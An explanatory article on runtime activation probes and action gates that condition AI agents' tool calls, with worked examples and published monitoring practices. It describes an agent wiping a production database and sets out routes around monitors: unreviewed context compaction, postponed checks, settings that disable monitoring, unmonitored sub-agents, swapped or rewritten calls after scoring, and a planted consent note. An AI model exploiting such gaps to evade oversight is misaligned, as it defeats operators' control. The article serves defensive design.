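# Runtime Probes and Concept Monitors as Conditions for AI Actions

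## Probes, concept detectors and action gates

A probe is a small classifier that computes a score from the numbers inside a running AI model for some property, such as whether the model is being deceptive or whether a user wants help with a cyberattack. Researchers first built probes to study models, but AI companies now run them on live systems too. This has made it practical to set rules that allow an AI system to delete a file or send a payment only if a named probe is running and its score is acceptable. Such rules mostly concern agents, which are language models connected to software that carries out commands, edits files and calls other services.

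*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe-based system that Anthropic built to guard its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and tried on a month of real traffic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google has put probes for cyber misuse into Gemini. Both systems screen conversations, whereas a rule about actions puts the probe between a model's request to do something and the software that does it.

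### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which adds adjustments to it. An activation is the list for one token at one layer. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers and uses lists of 8,192 numbers. A 1,000-token message therefore produces 80,000 activations, which the model has to compute anyway to answer.

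A single activation in a network layer is hard to interpret because it tends to respond to many unrelated things. A weighted sum of all the layer's activations can be much more informative. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear probe on this basis to see what the middle layers of a network contribute. They found that a linear classifier separated the categories better when it read from deeper layers, and they used probes to spot faults that the network's overall error rate did not reveal. Safety monitoring uses the same kind of probe to raise an alarm.

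### Building a probe

To train a simple probe, a developer collects texts, labels each one for the property of interest, runs them through the model, saves the activations at one layer, and fits a logistic regression that separates the two groups. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) treats this as the baseline that more sophisticated methods have to beat.

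Logistic regression learns one weight for each number in the activation, plus a constant. If w stands for the weights, x for the activation and b for the constant, the score is

σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The product w·x multiplies each number in x by its weight in w and adds up the results. The probe then adds b, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. For example, suppose a model's activations have only two numbers, with w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. For a token with x = (1.0, 0.4), the total is 2 × 1.0 − 1 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.1, and σ(1.1) is about 0.75. If the operator has set the threshold at 0.7, the probe flags this token.

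Training adjusts w and b to fit the labels. The usual penalty for an example is −ln(score) if the property is present and −ln(1 − score) if it is absent, so a score of 0.75 gives a penalty of 0.29 on a harmful example and 1.39 on a harmless one. Training ends when the total penalty stops falling. The resulting score looks like a probability, but treating it as one requires checking how often cases scored at 0.75 are actually harmful.

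Most of the work in building a probe goes into the labelled examples, because the probe learns whatever separates the two sets, which may not be what the label names. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built a probe to detect conversations in which the model's output could lead to serious harm. They had GPT-4o write the training texts, but particular words in the first batch gave away the label. So they had GPT-4o invent situations first and then write messages for each in varying tones, lengths and languages. They removed texts that GPT-4o itself rated as ambiguous, and used a word-counting classifier to find and remove those in which a few telltale words still dominated. Even then, the finished probe rated a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, and rated it low-stakes once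 they deleted the word "emergency".

The remaining choices are which layers the probe reads and where to set its threshold. McKenzie and colleagues picked layer 31 of Llama's 80 by cross-validation, repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic instead joined the activations from every layer, and more attacks got past the probe when they used fewer layers. The operator should set the threshold on labelled examples not used in training.

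Probes add little computation because they use activations the model has already produced. The Anthropic team estimates that a probe on all the layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running even a separate 4-billion-parameter model as the monitor needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. Only whoever runs the model gets this saving, because a customer who reaches it over the internet ordinarily receives text without the activations.

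### From token scores to one score

A probe scores every token, but a decision needs one score for the whole text, so the method of combining the token scores matters. Suppose five tokens have raw scores (the sum before σ) of −2.0, −1.5, 1.1, 0.9 and −1.0.

| Way of combining | Combined raw score | After σ | Flagged at 0.7? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | −0.5 | 0.38 | no |
| Last token only | −1.0 | 0.27 | no |
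| Maximum | 1.1 | 0.75 | yes |
| Highest average of two neighbouring tokens | 1.0 | 0.73 | yes |

The text and the probe are the same in every row, but the decisions differ. In a long, mostly harmless text, a short harmful passage has little effect on the mean, and Kramár and colleagues found that on very long inputs it can have almost none. Taking the maximum has the opposite weakness, because one token with an unusually high score is enough to flag the text. The rolling window in the last row is a compromise. If the fourth token had scored −0.9, the maximum would still flag the text, but the highest window score would drop to 0.1, or 0.52 after σ. For this reason, the Anthropic team averaged over 16 tokens in training. In deployment they switched to an exponential moving average, which blends each new token's score into a running value, so the system has to store only one number.

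An attention probe learns two sets of weights, one that scores each token for the concept and one that determines how much each token counts. McKenzie and colleagues show a message in which "jammer" scored high for the concept but most of the weight fell on "research" and "purposes", so the probe classed the message as low-stakes. This flexibility is useful, but users can probably exploit it. The same probe failed on prompts that advocated "responsible money laundering". Attention probes did best in their comparison of methods, though only slightly better than the plain mean, and probes that used only the last token did badly throughout.

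Training has a related difficulty. The labels usually describe a whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score at each point along the way, which matters for agents because they act in the middle of a conversation. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless paragraph, then one turns to weapons and the other does not. Ordinary training would pull the scores for the shared paragraph towards 0.5, because half of its labels are "harmful". Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic weighted the penalty towards the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm. The opening paragraph then has almost no effect on training, so the probe can keep its score low until something harmful appears.

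### Features learned without labels

A probe is one kind of concept detector, a term that covers any device that reads activations for a named concept. The main alternative is a feature of a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that learns to rebuild each activation x from a much longer list of numbers c, nearly all of which have to be zero for any given token. In its simplest form it minimises

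‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁,

where x̂ is the rebuilt activation, the first term punishes errors in the rebuilding, and the second punishes the use of many non-zero entries. Each entry of c is a feature. The autoencoder that Tillman and Mossing trained on GPT-4o had about 512,000 features, of which some 64 were active on a typical token. Nobody tells the network what to look for. The names come afterwards, usually from a language model that looks at texts on which a feature is active and guesses what they have in common.

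The guessed name for a feature can be a poor fit. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 name features from a language model, then measured the correlation between where each name predicted the feature would be active and where it was. Among the first five features in their dictionary, the best score was 0.57, for a feature that responded mainly to the number 5. The name "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, slightly worse than chance. They also examined a feature for apostrophes, which missed some because other features handled those in words like "don't". A rule that relied on a feature by name could likewise miss some of the cases its name describes. The model was tiny and the work is three years old, but a name given to a feature after it is found still needs testing.

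Labelled probes have a better record than sparse autoencoder features at detecting concepts that can be specified in advance. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) review a comparison on 113 classification tasks in which classifiers built on autoencoder features did no better than classifiers built on the raw activations. They suggest this is because the autoencoder's reconstruction carries less information than the original activation. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a labelled probe could predict the error in a physics model's estimate of direction, but no single feature passed the tests for that task.

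Tillman and Mossing got a different result. They took the highest value of each autoencoder feature across all tokens and trained a classifier on those values using labels. It outperformed a probe on raw activations. The disagreement remains unresolved, but their method still needs labels and is effectively a probe applied to an autoencoder's output. Peng and colleagues see the main strength of autoencoders as finding concepts that nobody thought to look for. A rule about actions has to name its concept before the action happens, so the labelled probe is the natural default.

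### Counting errors

Here are nine invented requests from an agent, with scores from an imaginary probe for unauthorised damage and a threshold of 0.7.

| Request | Harmful? | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the live customer database, unasked | yes | 0.95 | yes |
| Switch off backups, unasked | yes | 0.80 | yes |
| Wipe the access logs, unasked | yes | 0.75 | yes |
| Overwrite a live settings file, unasked | yes | 0.40 | no |
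| Delete an old test database, as instructed | no | 0.72 | yes |
| Restart a server, as instructed | no | 0.50 | no |
| Rename a column in a test table | no | 0.30 | no |
| Run the test suite | no | 0.20 | no |
| Read a log file | no | 0.10 | no |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the probe flags, here one in five, or 20%. The false negative rate is the share of harmful cases that it misses, here one in four, or 25%. Changing the threshold to reduce one rate tends to raise the other. At 0.35, the probe catches all four harmful requests but also flags two of the five harmless ones, a false positive rate of 40%.

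Research papers more often report the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one. Ties count half:

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻),

where S⁺ is the score of a harmful case and S⁻ that of a harmless one. The table contains 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs. The harmful request wins in 18 of them, because the settings file at 0.40 loses to the instructed deletion and to the restart. The AUROC is therefore 0.90. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.

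The AUROC stays at 0.90 wherever the threshold is set, because its formula contains no threshold. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, objects to relying on it for this reason, since an operator has to choose a threshold and handle the resulting alarms. For example, the probes of McKenzie and colleagues had an average AUROC above 0.91 on unfamiliar test data, but the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases when false positives were held to 1%.

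### Tool calls and the action gate

A language model produces only text, so it can't delete a database by itself. It can write a tool call, which is a request to run something outside the model. In Microsoft's developer lesson *Use the functions tool*, the model returns a structured request, the developer's code runs the function, and the result goes back to the model. OpenAI's *Function calling* likewise describes the developer's code as taking "actions suggested by the model". Aalto University's *Tools, Agents, and Workflow Automation* teaches a version in which the application inspects and validates the request before executing anything.

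An action gate checks an agent's tool call before it runs. Suppose an agent told to tidy up a test system issues a call to delete the live customer database. The gate holds the call, finds the rule for deletions, and looks up the score from the probe named in that rule. If the threshold is 0.7, a score of 0.2 lets the call through and the database is deleted. At 0.95, the gate blocks the call or refers it to a person.

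A probe can produce a score early enough to gate an action. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) describes a probe that computes its score from the activation at the last token of the model's input, before the model writes any of the call. For a model that reasons in private first, a second probe reads the reasoning tokens, which also come before the call.

Something like the deletion example happened in April 2026, when a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 wiped the live database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, and all its backups in nine seconds. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to a summary that the OECD marks as AI-generated in *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Crane, the company's founder, blamed the systems around the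 model more than the model itself, because the hosting company's interface let one call erase the live data and the backups with no confirmation step.

A gate would fill that gap, but it's much less clear that a probe would have flagged the action. According to the OECD, the agent had misread a routine task, so a probe for deception or malice might well have detected nothing. The rule would have had to include a probe for destructive mistakes or simply require a person to confirm every deletion.

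## What a monitoring requirement can demand

Suppose PocketOS had gated its agent with the rule "the destructive-action probe must be active before the agent deletes anything". An engineer could comply by running the probe and ignoring its score, or by running a probe that was built for last year's model and never tested on the current one.

"Must be active" runs together three demands. An operating condition requires that the named monitor ran and produced a reading for this action. A reading condition requires that the score lies on the permitted side of its threshold. A validation condition requires that someone has tested the monitor for this model version and this kind of use. A full rule joins them for every monitor that it names:

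allow(a) ⇔ P(a) ∧ ⋀ₘ [ V(m, a) ∧ O(m, a) ∧ R(m, a) ].

Here a is the action, and P(a) stands for the ordinary permissions, such as whether this agent may access the database at all. V, O and R are the validation, operating and reading conditions for monitor m. The sign ∧ means "and", and the large ⋀ applies the bracketed conditions to every monitor on the list, so a single failed condition blocks the action.

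Take an agent that asks to delete an old test database, with one named probe and a threshold of 0.7.

| What happened | Validation | Operating | Reading | Full rule | Operating condition alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested probe scores 0.20 | holds | holds | holds | allow | allow |
| Tested probe scores 0.95 | holds | holds | fails | refuse | allow |
| Tested probe returns nothing | holds | fails | no score | refuse | refuse |
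| Untested probe scores 0.20 | fails | holds | holds | refuse | allow |

The operating condition alone allows the deletion even when the probe reads 0.95, because the probe did run. Adding the reading condition blocks the deletion at 0.95. If an untested probe reads 0.20, only the validation condition blocks the deletion, because a tested probe could give the same reading.

A gate can check the operating and reading conditions by itself, but validation is harder. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, argues that software can enforce a requirement at the moment of action only if the relevant facts are observable beforehand and the rule needs little judgement. Deciding whether a probe has been tested well enough takes a lot of judgement, so people have to do it in advance and record the approved pairings of probe and model. The gate then only has to look up the pairing.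 *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar check on the agent itself. When a task starts, the policy engine computes a hash (a short fingerprint of a file's contents) of the running agent's definition and compares it with the registered one. A gate could do the same with the weights of the model and the probe.

### OpenAI's requirement of August 2026

OpenAI adopted such a requirement in the summer of 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a monitoring system that starts with activation classifiers, which inspect the model's internal activity at every token it generates. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement-learning training and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its model Sol. After deciding on 7 August that a newer model, Astra, might have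 critical cyberattack capabilities, OpenAI extended the requirement to cover Astra whenever it runs with tools.

This is an operating condition because it specifies a monitoring system and the work during which that system must run. The sentence about Sol covers training and evaluations but not ordinary use of Sol with tools, although OpenAI says its earlier monitoring already focused on internal deployments and training runs of its frontier models.

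OpenAI attaches consequences to the readings, but they come too late to count as a reading condition on each action. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging something concerning. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. By comparison, the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. OpenAI's process is closer to a reading condition on whether a piece of work may continue.

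OpenAI's August announcement does not require the classifiers to pass a test on each new model version before work goes ahead, although OpenAI writes that it is running smaller training runs and evaluations partly to "validate our safeguards". OpenAI's safety page for GPT-6 Astra mentions "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", but this tests the model, which could pass while the probe was out of date. The announcement also does not specify what happens to a training run if the classifiers stop producing scores.

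OpenAI paused training runs while it put new safety and security requirements in place, and it restarted the largest on 28 August, once the requirements were in force. A precondition like this applies once to a whole run, whereas an action gate applies at every tool call.

### Switched on or firing

The word "active" is also ambiguous, even in a rule meant only to require that a detector be running. In everyday speech, a detector is active when it is on. Researchers who work with activations often call a concept active when its detector fires. *ActivationReasoning* (Helff, Härle and colleagues, 2025) defines each concept by a name, a scoring function and a threshold above which "the concept is considered active". On that usage, a rule that the deception detector must be active would allow an action only when the model appeared to be deceiving someone.

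Whether a concept counts as active also depends on the threshold. Helff and colleagues choose it from labelled examples where they have them. When a person assigns a feature to a concept by hand, the threshold defaults to zero, so any positive value makes the concept active. A concept's state can also change from word to word. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) uses concept probes to follow concepts as they strengthen and fade while the model's input grows. A rule-writer would do better to avoid the word "active" and require that the monitor has run and that its score is below a stated number.

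### Absence of harm and presence of consent

The reading conditions so far have required the absence of something harmful, but a rule could instead require the presence of something good. For example, it might let an agent pay an invoice only if a probe indicates that the model represents the user as having consented.

A rule that allows a payment only if a consent probe fires reverses the roles of the two kinds of error. The dangerous error is a miss for a fraud probe but a false alarm for a consent probe. If a consent probe fires on 90% of the payments a user approved and 5% of those the user did not, the rule blocks one approved payment in ten and lets through one unapproved payment in twenty. A consent probe is safer when it gets stuck at zero, because the rule then blocks every payment, whereas a fraud probe stuck at zero lets everything through.

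The scores for the two demands also mean different things. A low fraud score means only that one probe found no sign of fraud, while a high consent score means at most that the model represents the user as having consented, which may be false. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a shopping agent that reads a planted note claiming that the customer has already approved a charge. If the model believed the note, an accurate consent probe would presumably give a high score, and the money would go to the attacker.

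LeanGuard, the gate that Sankar and colleagues built, checks for consent outside the model. The surrounding software records the customer's confirmation and ties it to the exact action, its arguments and the current state of the account. Each confirmation also works only once, so approval of one payment can't authorise a different amount or a repeat. In tests with five Qwen models on a benchmark of simulated customer service, LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls, of which 338 were changes that the customer had not confirmed.

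These records can also be wrong. In the experiments, a language model simulated the confirmation screen, and an audit found that it sometimes generated confirmations incorrectly. Still, a record of what the user approved is much better evidence of consent than a reading of what the model believes. A consent probe might be a useful extra check, since a valid record with a low probe score could mean that the agent is acting for some other reason.

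### When a reading is missing

Suppose an agent asks to pay a supplier €900, and the rule names two probes, each with a threshold of 0.7. One tests for fraud, and the other tests for prompt injection, which is text planted in a web page, email or tool result to give the agent orders. The fraud probe returns 0.12, and the injection probe returns no score.

Under a fail-closed rule, the operating condition fails for the injection probe, so the gate refuses the payment. Under a fail-open rule, the gate drops the missing probe from the list and allows the payment because 0.12 is below 0.7. The rules differ only when a reading is missing, so both would have allowed the payment if the injection probe had returned 0.30 and refused it if the probe had returned 0.85.

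A developer can build a fail-open gate by accident. If the software compares only the highest score it has received with the threshold, and another probe returned 0.12, it will use 0.12 whether the injection probe returned 0.05 or crashed.

A fail-closed rule refuses an action whenever a monitor fails to return a score, which happens more often as monitors are added. If each probe independently fails once in 1,000 actions, a rule with two probes refuses about 0.2% of actions for this reason, and a rule with twenty refuses about 2%. *GateWatch* (2026) points out that monitoring in production may require many probes alongside one model, so the larger figure is plausible. An attacker who knows how to crash a monitor could also use a fail-closed rule to halt the agent's work, though under a fail-open rule the same attacker would get a payment the monitor never checked.

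Whether a rule should fail closed or fail open when a score is missing depends on the action. Koch lists mistakes that are hard to undo among the reasons to intervene before an action runs, which favours a fail-closed rule for payments and deletions. An operator might reasonably accept a fail-open rule for reading a log file with nothing sensitive in it, and look into the missing score later.

### Why an error must not count as "false"

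Suppose the rule for the payment is "allow it if no injection was detected", and the software records the crash as "detected: false". The word "no" turns that false into true, so the rule allows the payment. An "or" can cause a similar problem. Under "allow it if the payee is on the approved list or no injection was detected", the same crash allows a payment to someone who isn't on the list.

Sankar and colleagues designed LeanGuard to close this route. Its rules are programs in Lean, a language in which a computer can also check mathematical proofs. Evaluating a rule can give true, false or an error, and missing or malformed data gives an error. LeanGuard then allows a call only if

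(at least one permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no forbid holds) ∧ (no error occurred).

A permit places the call in an authorised class, a requirement adds an obligation, and a forbid rules the call out. In the payment example, "injection score of 0.7 or more" would be a forbid. If the score is missing, that condition isn't met, and a carelessly designed system would make the payment. LeanGuard's last term blocks the call when the score is missing, regardless of the values of the other terms.

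Sankar and colleagues proved that LeanGuard allows a call only when this formula is satisfied, assuming that the data it receives, such as order records and account balances, are accurate. A probe score could enter the formula in the same way, but the proof would not guarantee that the score was right.

Their results also give some idea of how often strictness about errors makes harmless tasks fail. On a second benchmark, which mixes harmless tasks with attacks, 1,918 harmless tasks succeeded without LeanGuard and failed with it. A fail-closed check was the first obstacle in only 103 of them. Half failed because LeanGuard had blocked patient registration in the medical tasks, and most of the rest failed because the test set-up gave the agent no authority to change anything.

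Cedar, an open-source language for access rules, handles errors the other way. It refuses any request that no rule permits, and a forbid rule overrides any permit rule, but it skips a rule that produces an error when evaluated. According to a comment in Cedar's source code, the decision will be "as if the erroring policy did not exist".

In Cedar, the wording of a probe rule determines whether an error blocks an action or lets it through. Suppose one rule permits all payments and another forbids them when the injection score is 0.7 or more. If a missing score causes an error in the second rule, Cedar ignores that rule and allows the payment. Suppose instead that the only rule permits payments when the injection score is below 0.7. Cedar then ignores the permit after the same error and refuses the payment by default. AWS already uses Cedar rules in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* to decide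 whether an agent's request may reach a tool.

### Hard cases

A gate can receive a score even when the monitor has failed. If the injection probe crashes and the software around it fills in a zero, even a fail-closed gate would let the payment through, because zero is below 0.7. The operating condition has failed, since no probe read the activations for this payment, but the gate can detect that only if the monitor reports its status separately from its score. The zero itself is weak evidence of a crash, because σ never quite reaches 0 but rounding can take it there. Some ways of storing scores remove even this evidence. Helff and colleagues subtract the threshold from each score and replace negative results with zero. With a threshold of 0.7, scores of 0.12 and 0.69 would both become 0 and look the same as a crash.

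A probe trained on an earlier checkpoint (a saved version of the model) may run on a newer one without raising an error. If both checkpoints produce activations of the same length, the probe still outputs a plausible score. The operating and reading conditions can both hold, but the validation condition fails until someone tests the old probe on the new checkpoint. That condition doesn't require retraining, since the old probe may still work well.

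A score taken on the prompt is a less clear-cut case. The probe in *PRISM* (2026) reads only the end of the model's input and predicts whether the response will contain an unsafe tool call. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) also takes a reading at the end of the prompt, but uses it to steer the model towards calling a tool or answering directly, so that these decisions are better and more efficient. Neither reading would be enough if it were taken once, at the user's opening request, and the agent then made nine tool calls, because by the ninth the agent may have read a web page with an injected instruction. The operating condition requires a reading for this action, so the gate needs a new score each time. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reads the model's state immediately before each action.

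Even a fresh score may be computed before the model has chosen the amount and the payee. If those details matter, the rule must require the monitor to read the tool call's tokens too, and the gate must match the score to that exact call, much as LeanGuard does with consent.

The last case is an agent that hands the payment to a sub-agent, perhaps running on a smaller model with no probes. A rule that "the main agent must be monitored" is then satisfied even though the sub-agent making the payment may be unmonitored. The formula has the same problem. If nobody has assigned a monitor to the sub-agent, its list of monitors is empty, and a condition on every member of an empty list counts as true, so the gate would allow the payment even though no probe had run. To prevent this, the rule should apply to every payment, whichever agent requests it, and refuse any payment with an empty list of monitors.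 *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a gate with this wider scope, where a text classifier scores every action by agents and sub-agents against every rule in force.

### Probes in published policy languages

Several groups have published languages for writing rules about agents, but none of those described here appears to list activation probes among the things a rule can test. The draft Agent Policy Specification's *Tool Call Policy* lets rules inspect the tool's name, its arguments, the message that produced the call, and information about the agent and session. In Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine*, conditions match fields such as the agent's identity, the number of calls and the tokens used. *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (2026) describes rules about which actions led to which others.

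Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, part of its Agent Governance Toolkit, could also accommodate a probe. Before a tool call runs, a rule can draw on "annotators", which may be classifiers, language models or outside services, and a developer could register a probe as a classifier. ACS blocks the action if the system fails at runtime. But if the probe crashed and returned zero, ACS would treat the zero as a normal result unless the developer also passed on the probe's status.

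In Helff and colleagues' system, users write logical rules, including rules with "not", directly over concepts in the activations. One rule derives the concept "Golden Gate Bridge" from "bridge", "San Francisco" and "USA". The rules produce new concepts or steer the model's output, but they don't determine whether a tool call may run.

The closest comparison to a probe condition is in *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a policy engine built mainly at Google. A Sapien policy specifies which tool calls an agent may make and in what order, and ordinary code checks most of the details. For questions that code can't settle, a rule can send a yes/no question to a language model. If a user asks the agent to summarise a document and email it to Alice, the rule fixes Alice's address in code and uses the language model to check whether the email is a faithful summary. The model receives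 only the document and the email. Like a probe, it returns a fallible judgement about meaning, but it reads text rather than activations, and anyone can write a new question for it without training anything.

Tiffany and colleagues allow these judgements only to narrow what the rest of the policy permits. If an attacker fools the language model, the agent can still send only one email, and only to Alice. They tested security by assuming that every such check passed, and the rest of the policy still ruled out 93% to 95% of 949 attacks on a standard benchmark. On longer and more realistic tasks, it ruled out 62% to 85% of attacks.

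The formula at the start of this section keeps probes within the same limit, because a good score can't allow anything that P(a) forbids. A rule that accepted a high consent score in place of the user's permission would break that limit, and an attacker who fooled the model could then get approval for an action the user never permitted.

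## Enforcing the requirement before an action runs

Suppose again that an agent tries to pay a supplier €900, and the rule names a fraud probe and an injection probe. With an action gate, the payment goes through six steps.

1. The model writes the call, which names the payment tool, the supplier's account and the amount. The probes score the activations as the model produces these tokens.
2. The runtime, which is the software that runs the agent and carries its requests to the tools, recognises a complete call and suspends it. Nothing has reached the bank yet.
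3. The gate fetches a reading from each probe in the rule. A useful reading contains the score, a status that shows whether the probe finished, the versions of the probe and the model, and an identifier for the call.
4. The gate evaluates the rule, including the ordinary permissions. For a payment, the rule should fail closed.
5. If the rule allows the payment, the gate sends the bank exactly the call that the probes scored. Otherwise it returns a refusal to the agent or passes the call to a person.
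6. The gate logs the call, the readings, the thresholds and the decision, whether or not it allowed the payment.

When an action is hard to undo, the gate should log its decision before acting and add the result, such as the bank's response, afterwards. If it sends the payment first and crashes before writing the entry, the operator has no record of the scores used to approve it.

The wait in step 2 can be short, because a probe's score is ready almost as soon as the model finishes the call. A developer could try to save that time by sending the call to the tool and the monitor at the same time, but a fast tool would then send the money before the score arrived.

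An agent whose action is refused can try something else. OpenAI tested this with Astra in simulated office tasks that began just after an automated reviewer had denied an action. The model could stop, look for a safer method, retry a similar command, or exploit a poor configuration to get round the reviewer. OpenAI counted the last two as failures. It reports that Astra never tried to circumvent the reviewer, but a gate also has to stop models that would try from getting round it.

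### Closing the other routes

A gate on the payment tool only checks payments made through that tool. If the agent can run shell commands and finds the bank's access key in a file, it can send a payment request directly, and the gate will never look up a score. The general remedy is to check every access to every protected object, which Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) called complete mediation in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*.

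The simplest way to achieve this for payments is to give the bank's key only to the gate, so that a direct request from the agent fails. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) applies a similar principle to cyberattack tests of its models. By default, the test environment should allow only one outside connection, to the model itself, and the access keys for that connection should stay outside the environment.

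A rule that requires the destructive-action probe only for a tool called "delete" misses deletions made through a general-purpose tool such as a shell. It is safer for the operator to require the probe for every shell command that can reach live data than to look for deletions in the command's text, because a script can hide them.

Outside testers have found ways that agents' actions can go unmonitored at both OpenAI and Anthropic. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, spent three weeks in July and August 2026 testing the version of OpenAI's internal monitoring that ran until 21 July. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) summarises their findings. About 10% of the traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that should have been monitored may have escaped review between May and July, because the system didn't review the points at which an agent condenses its earlier work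 to free up space. The monitor also ran only when the agent handed control back to the user, so an agent could postpone the check indefinitely by continuing to act. Two client-controlled settings in the request switched off monitoring for new agents. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses.

METR researcher David Rein found that changing one environment variable made Anthropic's monitoring much less likely to cover an agent's traffic. A bug also left calls to sub-agents unreviewed, and Anthropic fixed it in less than a day, according to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026).

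These systems reviewed agents' work without delaying it, but the same gaps would make a gate ineffective. If the gate looked up scores only when the agent handed back control, every earlier call would run without a score check.

OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that can stop any research job that uses a model. Each job sends an ID with every request for model output. The inference engine, which is the software that runs the model, then checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI put the control in the inference layer because that layer has a small number of uniform paths, while the code for research jobs is decentralised and changes often. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* adds that OpenAI constantly checks for models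 running outside the system.

Control Room is also fail-closed, meaning the inference engine denies every request if Control Room is unavailable. A job that runs an agent needs an approved safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the work is safe enough to do. This requirement resembles a validation condition for the whole job, but it doesn't by itself require anyone to have tested a particular probe.

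Control Room withholds the model's next output. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the job's own code may keep running after OpenAI stops the job, so a payment already on its way to the bank would presumably go through. A gate at the tool can hold that one payment while the rest of the job continues, but someone has to put a gate in front of every tool.

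### Binding a reading to a call

Suppose both probes give the €900 payment low scores, and the amount changes to €9,000 before the gate sends it. The log contains two acceptable scores, but the bank receives an order that neither probe scored. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. It can happen without an attacker. For example, a template might fill in the account number after the check, or a person might edit the amount on an approval screen.

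A hash can catch the change. The software writes the final call in a standard form, so that identical calls always give identical text, and computes

h = H(tool ‖ arguments ‖ agent ‖ session ‖ call number).

Here ‖ joins the items with a separator, and H is a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output. The monitor stores h with its score. Just before sending the call, the gate computes the hash again from what it is about to send and refuses the call if the hashes differ, as they would if 900 had been changed to 9,000. Because the hash includes the call number and the gate accepts each number only once, the agent can't use one good reading for two identical payments.

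The hash protects only what goes into it. If the call is "run deploy.sh", the agent could get a low score for a harmless script and then rewrite the file before the command runs, and the hash of the command would still match. To prevent this, the gate can include the script's contents in the hash and run its own copy. A call to delete "the test database" has the same weakness if another process can change which database that name refers to.

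Binding a score to a call is harder for a probe than for a classifier that reads text. A text classifier can score any call, whoever wrote it, but a probe's score comes from the model's activations during one run. If a person corrects the amount in a call to €850, the model never wrote "850", so the corrected call has no activations to score. The operator could run the new text through the model and score that, but the model would be reading the amount instead of choosing it, and the probe might behave differently. Sending the correction back to the agent is cleaner, because the agent then proposes a new call that can be scored.

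A model may also write several tool calls in one turn. Each call needs a score computed from its own tokens. Otherwise, two harmless calls could lower the score of a harmful one.

Reusing a decision creates a similar gap even when nobody alters the call. Control Room handles so many requests that it caches each permission decision and reuses it for a short time. A job can therefore keep receiving model output for up to 35 seconds after someone orders it to stop. Saltzer and Schroeder warned designers in 1975 to be sceptical of proposals to save time by remembering the result of a check. The delay matters little to a training run that lasts for weeks, but 35 seconds is nearly four times as long as the PocketOS deletion took. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

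### What each placement can prevent

Besides gating an action before it runs, a developer can use a probe's score to interrupt an action under way, alert a person, or inform a review after the agent has finished. The developer can also let the agent see the score.

| Arrangement | When the reading takes effect | The first harmful call | What it can still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate before the action | Before the tool receives the call | Blocked if the monitor flags it | The harm itself |
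| Monitor during the action | While the tool is working | Starts | The rest of a long action |
| Delayed alert | Minutes later, when a person responds | Usually finishes | Later actions in the same task |
| Audit after the action | After the session | Finishes | Repeats in later sessions |
| Probe the agent may consult | When the agent asks | Stopped only if the agent asks and holds back | Some honest mistakes |

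Suppose an agent starts copying 10,000 customer records to an outside address at 100 records a second. A gate that flags the call protects all of them. A monitor that needs five seconds to detect the copying lets 500 records out. An alert that reaches someone after 15 minutes protects none, since the copying takes 100 seconds, although that person can still stop the agent from using what it copied. A monitor that runs during the action helps little with a payment, because a transfer made in one request can't be interrupted partway.

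An audit comes too late to stop the action it examines, but it can draw on more evidence than a gate can. The reviewer can see what the tool did and how a series of innocent-looking calls fitted together. In March 2026, OpenAI audited its internal coding agents by reviewing their sessions after they ended, according to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026).

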